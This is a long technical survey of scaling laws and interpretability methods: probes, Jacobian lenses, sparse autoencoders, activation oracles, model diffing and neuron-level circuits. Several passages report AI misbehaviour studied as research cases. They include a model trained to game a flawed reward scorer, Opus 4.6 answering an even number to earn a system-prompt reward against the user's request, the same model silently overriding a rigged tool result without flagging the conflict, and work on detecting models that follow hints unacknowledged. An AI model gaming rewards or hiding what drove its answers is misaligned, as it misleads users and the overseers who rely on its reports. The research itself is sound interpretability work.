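Both sides of this dispute mostly based their curves on one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

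This can produce a jump even when the odds of success change gradually. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the most common result changes from failure to success, while the average rises by only a fifth of the gap between the clusters. Zhao and colleagues found that the most common accuracy rose sharply at a certain size, but the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. Someone who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the seeds.

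The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not produce them. There was also a minimum size. No one-layer model could add the longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the size at which a published curve jumps may greatly overstate how large a model needs to be.

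Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer. They then trained each model further on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. With 10% exam questions in the mixture, the 80 versions of the half-billion-parameter model formed two clusters. One scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or more. These results are better evidence of how models learn the format than of how they learn the subjects. Resetting two parts of a trained model also only approximates training it again from scratch.

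Size does not always determine which rule a model learns. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule perfectly.

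So the metric explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. Some training runs acquire a skill that others of the same size lack, and size mainly changes the chance that a run acquires it.

### A smooth curve made of many skills

A smooth scaling curve can hide sudden changes, just as the loss curve of a single training run can. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first.

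In a simplified version of the argument, number the skills from the most to the least used, and suppose that a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$ needs skill $k$. Learning a skill lowers the loss on those tokens by a fixed amount. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills then has an avoidable loss proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+a)}\approx\frac{n^{-a}}{a}.$$

If the number of skills a model can hold grows in proportion to its parameters, this loss falls as $N^{-a}$, which is the size term of the Chinchilla law. A model still gains each skill all at once, but there are so many skills, and most are used so rarely, that the average loss falls smoothly.

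This theory links scale to what is inside the model, because each skill could have its own mechanism. Induction heads, which ordinary transformers need two layers to form, are a plausible example. To look for these skills, or quanta, in language models, Michaud and colleagues grouped predictions that similar changes to the weights would improve. They tentatively found that the frequencies of the skills roughly follow the power law the theory requires.

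The theory predicts the effect of data less accurately. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the exponent for data should be $a/(1+a)$. With the re-fitted size exponent, $a = 0.35$, this gives 0.26, but Besiroglu and colleagues measured 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time.

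Other findings suggest that skills are less orderly than this. Zhao and colleagues found that models of the same size with the same training data can end up with different skills, which should not happen if networks learn skills in a strict order. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that internal features built up gradually before the model suddenly mastered a task, so a skill that looks like a single unit from outside may have many parts.

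### Predicting test scores from small models

Developers want to forecast test scores as well as loss, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of scaling laws for test scores extrapolate reliably. Small models often score near zero, so their scores show no trend that could be extended to larger models.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by making the test easier. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token, and vary the amount of help $H$. They then fit accuracy with an S-shaped curve in both help and scale,

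$$\text{accuracy}\approx\sigma(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3),$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of the training computation, $\sigma$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1, and the full version has extra constants for a floor and a ceiling. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

They tried this on Delphi, a series of open models, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With hints from a stronger model, they fitted the curve to models trained with at most $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. The curve predicted the 25.9% score of a model trained with a thousand times as many operations to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

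The result also bears on emergence. Without hints, Delphi models score near zero until about $10^{22}$ operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from $9\times10^{18}$ operations upwards scores above 7%. The small models already differed in ways that the test without hints could not detect. Completing a half-finished solution is easier than solving the problem alone, but the two tasks are related closely enough for scores on one to help forecast scores on the other. However, the forecast is of an average score. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three seeds at each smaller scale and had only one model at the largest, so they could not check whether runs at that scale split into clusters.

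### Towards a theory of scaling

A forecast can be accurate without explaining anything. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network trained to predict how other models' scores will develop. The network's average error on 66 tasks is 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve, but its forecasts don't explain why a score rises. Biderman and colleagues point out more generally that someone could predict a property by fitting past runs without knowing what drives it.

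In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a real theory of deep learning is beginning to form, which they call learning mechanics. They point to simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, to limits such as infinitely wide networks, and to regularities that recur across very different models. They class scaling laws with Kepler's and Hooke's laws, as simple rules that people found by measurement. A mature theory would derive such rules from a description of training and deal mostly with aggregate quantities such as loss. They expect it to complement the study of individual mechanisms much as physics complements biology.

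In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) treat training as noisy gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss and derive a formula for the expected loss. The formula has counterparts to the three terms of the Chinchilla law, plus a fourth for the noise from training on small batches of text. When they fitted the Chinchilla law to the low-compute part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data, its predictions got worse for runs with 50 times the computation. In experiments on models with up to 2 billion parameters, their formula predicted losses better than the Chinchilla law did, at up to 1,000 times the computation used for fitting. It can also predict the effect of changing the batch size, which the Chinchilla law cannot. Li and Maddison derive the shape of the curve from theory, but they still have to estimate its exponents from training runs.

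## What do internal representations contain, and does the model use it?

Training curves and scaling laws show when a behaviour appears and how likely a model of a given size is to acquire it, but not what a trained model computes between receiving a question and answering it. Researchers study that computation by examining the model's activations, most often the residual stream, and trying to work out what information they carry.

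A model's internal state can carry information that the model doesn't use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about which ink the printer had in stock, but a traveller's route depends only on the information about the streets. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Reading the activations can establish the first condition, but establishing the causal role requires an intervention.

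### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain layer registers which words are verbs. She runs the model on labelled sentences, saves the activation vector $h$ at each word, and fits

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the word is a verb, training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. She then scores the probe on new sentences. High accuracy means that a single weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of such work, mostly between 2016 and 2019, that catalogued the information present in language models' layers.

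Part of a probe's accuracy can come from the probe's own learning. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any $d+1$ points, whatever their labels. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers could therefore fit random labels on 4,000 words. Testing on new sentences detects this, but many of the same words occur in both the training and test sentences, so the probe may have memorised that "walk" is usually a verb.

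A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can only succeed by recognising individual words. Suppose a large probe for verbs scores 97% on the real labels and 93% on arbitrary ones, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70%. The linear probe is better evidence that the layer encodes verbs, despite its lower accuracy, because it memorises less. But neither result shows whether later layers use the information.

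### Concepts as directions

The weights $w$ of a linear probe form a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far each activation extends along it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode concepts in just this way. Each concept has a fixed direction $\phi$, the projection $\phi\cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding $\phi$ to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. In the strong version, this holds for every concept, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions,

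$$h\approx\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i .$$

The weak version of the claim covers only some concepts. The directions in the residual stream need not line up with single coordinates, because no operation there treats the coordinates separately. There can be more directions than dimensions if the directions overlap, an idea called superposition.

Success with linear probes and steering supports the weak version of the hypothesis. The strong version has clear exceptions. Some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to add numbers place each number $a$ on a circle, at $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$. The projection onto the first axis is $\cos wa$, which is the same for $a$ and $-a$. Projecting onto any other single direction also gives some different numbers the same value, so both coordinates are needed to identify the number. Barez and colleagues also list concepts spread over several interacting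 subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings.

### Three tests of use

To test whether a model uses a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher can change the activations while the model is running.

- Ablation removes the direction: $h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v$.
- Steering adds some amount $\alpha$ of it: $h' = h+\alpha v$. A common choice of direction is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it.
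- Patching copies an activation, or one part of it, from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the output moves towards that of the first input.

These tests are needed because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model has two activations. Let $h_1$ be $+1$ if the input is in French and $-1$ if it isn't. Let $h_2$ be any number between $-1$ and $1$, unrelated to the language, and let the model answer "yes" if $h_2$ is positive and "no" otherwise. A probe with direction $v=(1,0)$ reads the language perfectly. For the French input $h=(1,\ 0.5)$, the model answers "yes". Ablating $v$ gives $(0,\ 0.5)$, and the answer is still "yes". Steering along $v$ changes only $h_1$, so no value of $\alpha$ changes the answer. Patching also shows that the answer depends only on $h_2$. If another input has $h=(-1,\ -0.5)$, copying $h_1$ from the first input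 leaves its answer at "no", while copying $h_2$ changes it to "yes".

Ablation can also give a false positive in the same example. A probe along the tilted direction $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ also classifies the language perfectly, because $h_1+h_2$ always has the same sign as $h_1$. But ablating $u$ turns $(1,\ 0.5)$ into $(0.25,\ -0.25)$, and the answer flips to "no". A researcher who had found $u$ first would wrongly conclude that the model's answer depends on the language, when the ablation had also changed $h_2$. Both directions give perfect accuracy, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the probe will find.

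An ablation that changes nothing can also mislead, because the model may have backups, as with the six neurons behind "an". A direction that steers a behaviour may not be the model's only representation of it. Arditi et al. found a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that models may represent refusal in other ways too.

### Reading layers as words

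A probe tests for one property chosen in advance. A lens instead turns an activation into a ranked list of words, so it can reveal concepts nobody was looking for.

The logit lens is the simplest way to read what an internal representation contains. At the end of a transformer, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per token in the vocabulary converts the final residual stream into a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well in late layers but gives mostly noise in early ones, where the model encodes information differently. The tuned lens corrects for this difference by training a linear map for each layer to make the readout match the model's final prediction.

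Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a third version, the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at position $t$ would change the final residual stream at that position and all later ones, and then average over positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t},\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

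Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top words are those that, on average across texts, the activation would make the model more likely to produce now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

On a prompt where reaching the answer "red" depends on identifying the planet Mars, the tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which the AI company Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, offers an explanation. The tuned lens is fitted by regression, so it picks up whatever usually follows from the current activation, including conclusions the model has yet to compute. The Jacobian lens measures only the effect of a push too small to set off that further computation. A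 drawback is that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token.

Each word in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer. To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped pairs of concepts by exchanging how much of each concept's direction an activation contains, without changing the rest of the activation. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens gives "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 such prompts, swapping the unstated middle step for a random alternative produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

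Swapping the middle step ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer ("8"), which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then the number of legs. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* finds this evidence persuasive, though in a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

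The same method found a real case of information that is readable but unused. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model's answer changed to French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so a probe along that direction would have found it every time.

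The model must still have information about the text's language in some other form, because it continues the text in Spanish. An ablation or swap tests only one direction, and a concept may have several. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at roughly the right width, though no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it gave the right number, and numbers then appeared in the lens. A concept's absence from a lens is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

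The lens directions also make up only a small part of an activation, but a component's size is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. For unstated intermediate steps such as a country, Gurnee and colleagues took the average activation over prompts that imply the country and subtracted the average over all the prompts. A few lens directions could typically reproduce 10–15% of the resulting vector's variance. Swapping the part they reproduced changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the lens coordinates were held fixed.

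A lens can miss concepts that have no single-token name, and some readouts are unintelligible. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the Jacobian lens as clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less so for confirming them. A commenter on the review tested the lens as a detector of models that follow a hint without saying so. It scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a baseline that used only which words occur in the text, and the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set beforehand.

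### Sparse autoencoders

The Jacobian lens is limited to the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no list of concepts to begin with. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. Its first half turns an activation $h$ into coefficients $z_i\ge 0$, usually several times as many as there are numbers in $h$. Its second half multiplies each coefficient by a learned direction $d_i$ and adds up the results. Training minimises

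$$\Big\lVert h-\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients, without setting any coefficient to zero.

A learned direction, or feature, has no label, so researchers interpret it by collecting the texts on which its coefficient is largest and describing what those texts have in common, often with the help of a language model. Many features are easier to interpret than single neurons. Barez and colleagues set three tests for whether a feature is also part of the mechanism. Removing it should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and its effects should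 be limited to that concept.

The training formula causes some of the best-known SAE failures. Suppose a feature is present with strength $a$ and the SAE has found its direction exactly. The best coefficient $z$ then minimises $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which gives $z=a-\lambda/2$. So the SAE underestimates the strength of every feature, even when it has the direction right. Top-$k$ SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest coefficients, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. But Barez and colleagues report that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve results when researchers use the SAE.

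Researchers can check an SAE's reconstruction by feeding the rebuilt activations back into the model and measuring how much its loss rises. A small squared error does not guarantee a small rise in loss. In the experiment on unspoken middle steps, the part of a vector that had most of the effect on the answer made up only 10–15% of its variance, so an SAE could reconstruct the rest perfectly and still lose that part.

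Absorption is a subtler failure. Suppose the activation for the word "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for everything else about the word. An SAE can use both directions with coefficients of 1, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. Or it can learn a single direction of length 1 halfway between them and use it with a coefficient of $\sqrt2$. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$. The formula therefore favours an SAE whose "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". In a top-$k$ SAE, the merged direction takes up one of the $k$ active features instead of two.

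This makes an SAE feature an unreliable detector, and a linear probe can do better. The "starts with S" direction is still present in the activation for "short", so a probe trained on labelled words can use it. Researchers use probes to find absorption by looking for inputs on which the probe responds and the feature doesn't. Barez and colleagues consider probes the more direct tool when the concept is already known. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, similarly recommends starting with simple methods such as probing and steering and designing new ones only after those fail.

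Features also depend on the size of the SAE. In a larger one, a feature for "bank" may split into "investment bank" and "river bank", which is useful, or into several features that merely detect the word. The method can't identify which level of detail the model itself uses. A different random seed can also produce a substantially different set of features, and in a poorly tuned SAE, 10–50% of the features hardly ever activate.

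Defenders of SAEs can answer that SAEs are meant for discovery. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The researchers traced the estimated effects of SAE features on the answer and found a feature for "ends in 91" that was already active while the model processed the question. Its effect outweighed that of the "ends in 92" feature active on the tool's result. Few people would have thought to train a probe for numbers ending in 91. Other researchers are trying to make SAE features more trustworthy, for example by training the language model further together with its SAE so that the features'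 directions stay nearly perpendicular.

### Describing activations in plain language

Someone still has to work out what an SAE feature or a list of words means. A more ambitious method is to train a language model to describe activations in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the other model had learned to get the user to guess a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle's answers identified the word and the aim of the game. Training on more varied tasks made the oracles consistently better.

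It is hard to tell where a description comes from. The activations contain much of the input text, so the describing model might recover the text and answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six sets of questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country has. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained to describe activations scored 0.64 on average with access to them, the same as the ordinary Llama scored from the text alone. For a second model, Ministral, the score was higher with the text alone (0.68) than with activations (0.61).

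They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and gave the ordinary Llama only that reconstruction. Its scores again averaged 0.64, so success on these questions doesn't show that a description reveals anything about the model beyond its input. In another experiment, the describing model contained facts that the model under study lacked, and it often answered with those facts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also lists text reconstruction among the problems that make oracles hard to evaluate.

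Fraser-Taliente and colleagues change the training goal. In their natural language autoencoder, one language model writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and a second model, $R$, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. They train both to reduce the error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2 .$$

Training doesn't require a set of correct descriptions, although both models start with some training on summaries of the input text. The trained models recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely increased the error, which suggests that the describing model doesn't rely much on odd wording that only the other model can decode.

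The reconstruction step also allows a causal test. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, and changed related words too. They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house". The steering may simply have pushed the model towards a word in the edited text.

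A second test gives stronger evidence. A system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions. Steering with the difference between the original and edited versions made the model more likely to give odd numbers, and worked better than steering in a random direction. The edit didn't change any mention of the numbers, so it seems to have changed something the model uses to choose its answer.

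The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text, and their rate did not fall during training. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not include. General themes were more often right than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often right than isolated ones. These findings cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, while a claim about what the model expects or intends can be checked only by testing its consequences.

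Descriptions of a model's activations can also point to problems in its training data, which researchers can then check. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the question plausibly hinted at it, as if the model had inferred that the user was "really" a Russian speaker. This led the team to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. It is less clear how often this works. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen et al. in which AI agents with tools for reading activations, including oracles, predicted a model's behavior in altered situations no better than they did from the transcript alone.

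### Comparing a model before and after further training

Companies usually train a model first on large amounts of text and then, in a shorter stage called fine-tuning, on examples of the behaviour they want. Researchers use model diffing to find what fine-tuning changed. In the simplest method, they run the models from before and after fine-tuning on the same text, subtract one set of activations from the other, and interpret the average difference with a lens or by steering. This works because fine-tuning usually leaves most of the model's internal coordinates roughly unchanged.

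A crosscoder does the comparison feature by feature. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one shared list of coefficients $z$ for both models but gives each model its own directions:

$$h^{\text{before}}\approx\sum_i z_i\,d_i^{\text{before}},\qquad h^{\text{after}}\approx\sum_i z_i\,d_i^{\text{after}} .$$

If a feature's direction has almost no length in the first model and a substantial length in the second, fine-tuning may have added the feature. But crosscoders are sparse autoencoders, so a seemingly new feature can also result from how the crosscoder's training divided up the concepts.

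Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to compare models. After fine-tuning, words expressing empathy or concern about safety appeared in the readout while the model was still processing the user's message. In a model deliberately trained to get high scores from a flawed scoring system, the readout included "reward" and "bias". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls this result very impressive but warns that narrow training can fill a model's activations with the subject of that training, regardless of the prompt. A difference between two models may therefore reflect the subject of the training examples rather than the cause of the new behaviour.

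Removing a representation can show whether the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. After training, its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens. Ablating the directions for 63 such words raised the model's score on a test of deception from 0.05 to 0.23, which undid part of the improvement. The rest of the improvement must depend on words they didn't ablate or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

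## How much can a single neuron explain?

Probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders look for directions that combine many activations, and researchers must first choose or train those directions. Neurons are already part of the model, so if each one had a single function that a person could describe, researchers could study a network without training a second one to interpret it. In the early 2020s, much of the field decided that individual neurons mixed too many unrelated functions for this to work, but several groups reopened the question in 2026.

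### What a neuron does

A neuron in a simple MLP computes one weighted sum of the residual stream. In the gated MLPs of most current language models, it computes two and multiplies them, after passing one through a nonlinear function. Leaving out some rescaling, the activation of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x\,\sigma(x),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $g_i$ contains the weights of the gate and $u_i$ those of the input projection. SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The neuron then adds $a_i w_i$ to the stream. The vector $w_i$ is fixed once training ends, so all that varies from text to text is how much of it the neuron adds, and with which sign.

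Suppose the gate's sum is 4, which SiLU turns into 3.93. If the input projection is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If it is −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron subtracts its vector instead of adding it. If the gate's sum is −4, the activation is only about 0.14 in size for either projection, so the neuron does almost nothing. A neuron therefore has two poles, positive and negative, which can respond to different texts and have opposite effects.

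What makes a neuron fire can look quite different from what it writes into the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", but an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it writes $-w$, and anyone who interpreted $w$ without checking the sign would get the effect backwards.

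### How researchers study one

A full study of a neuron goes roughly like this:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and collect the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly, separately for each pole.
2. Write a description of what the passages have in common. A language model usually does this. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Choi et al. (2024) generated 20 descriptions per neuron and kept the one from which a second model could best predict the neuron's real activations.
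3. Test the description on new text, by asking a judge who sees only the description where the neuron will fire.
4. Apply a lens to $w$ to see which words the neuron makes more likely.
5. Ablate the neuron and measure how the output changes. Researchers set its activation either to zero or to its average over many texts. Zero is simpler, but it can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.
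6. Trace which earlier neurons drive this one and which later ones respond to it.

As with probes, only an intervention can show whether the neuron affects the answer. But ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time is slow, so researchers often start with an estimate. Let $m$ measure the behaviour, for example how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". For a prompt $x$ and an altered prompt $x'$, the effect of a neuron with activation $v$ is approximately

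$$\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

One backward pass through the model gives this number for every neuron. The calculation assumes that the output changes linearly with each neuron's activation, so researchers still check the highest-ranked neurons by intervening on them.

The effect of forcing a neuron on is easier to misread than the effect of switching it off. The website *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, an open model, up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. However, each push added a vector 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream. The replies show the vector's effect when it overwhelms nearly everything else, and the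 neuron may never have that effect at its normal strength.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers first interpreted neurons in image models, where some seemed to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Others, called polysemantic neurons, responded to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding.

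The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, a hypothesis that would explain it. Neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has no more features than dimensions. For example, if one neuron computes $f_1+f_2$ and another computes $f_1-f_2$, each responds to both features, even though there are only two features in two dimensions.

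Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that have to squeeze a list of features $x$ through too few numbers and then recover it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest case has two features and a single number $h$. Let each feature be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network could use $h$ for the first feature and always guess $p$ for the second, which gives an average squared error of $p(1-p)$. Or it could set $h=x_1-x_2$, and read the first feature from positive values and the second from negative ones. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out and the network misses both, so the average error is $2p^2$.

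If each feature is present 1% of the time, the error is 0.0099 for the first method and 0.0002 for the second. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one third. Most features of text are far rarer than that, since few sentences involve Texas or tornadoes. In larger toy models, the features formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, and the switch to sharing was abrupt. *Toy Models of Superposition* warned that it was very unclear how much of this carried over to real networks.

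If real networks store features in their neurons this way, their neurons are hard to interpret. Two features could share a neuron merely because they rarely occur together, so knowing one would not help identify the other. Sparse autoencoders became popular largely as a way to undo this supposed packing.

Early attempts to describe neurons in language models seemed to confirm the problem. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills et al., 2023) automated the writing and testing of descriptions. Nick Cammarata, who started that project at OpenAI, reports in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. He adds that in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

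The format of the descriptions may cause some of these failures. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description of a neuron with several distinct triggers becomes a vague generalisation that fits none of them. But the pessimistic view remained common. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still assumed that each neuron contributes to several features of a computation, in ways that depend on the context.

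### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether circuits built from neurons really are larger than circuits built from SAE features. The main task is subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent", it should prefer "is". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

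For each of four sentence types, they ranked the model's components on 300 pairs of sentences and took the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. On 40 new pairs, they then set everything outside the circuit to its average activation. They scored the result by

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit only})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing})},$$

where $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, and "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole preference. They also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and leaving the rest alone, which should remove the preference if the circuit is complete.

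About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which is as sparse as the circuits built from SAE features. Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways. First, those studies used the MLP's output, in which $W_2$ has already mixed all the neurons together. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so there is some reason to expect a concept to line up with a neuron, but no such reason for a coordinate of the output. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the studies ranked components with a noisier method, and a better one closed the rest of the gap with SAE features.

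A circuit of 200 neurons for choosing between "is" and "are" covers only that choice, not everything the model does to produce the sentence. The score measures the difference between the two words, so a neuron's effect cancels out if it boosts both equally. Neurons do have one clear advantage over SAE features, which is that they reproduce the MLP exactly, while SAE features only approximate the model's activations and leave part of them unexplained.

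In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues looked for the steps of a short chain of reasoning. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it had to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer. They hand-picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

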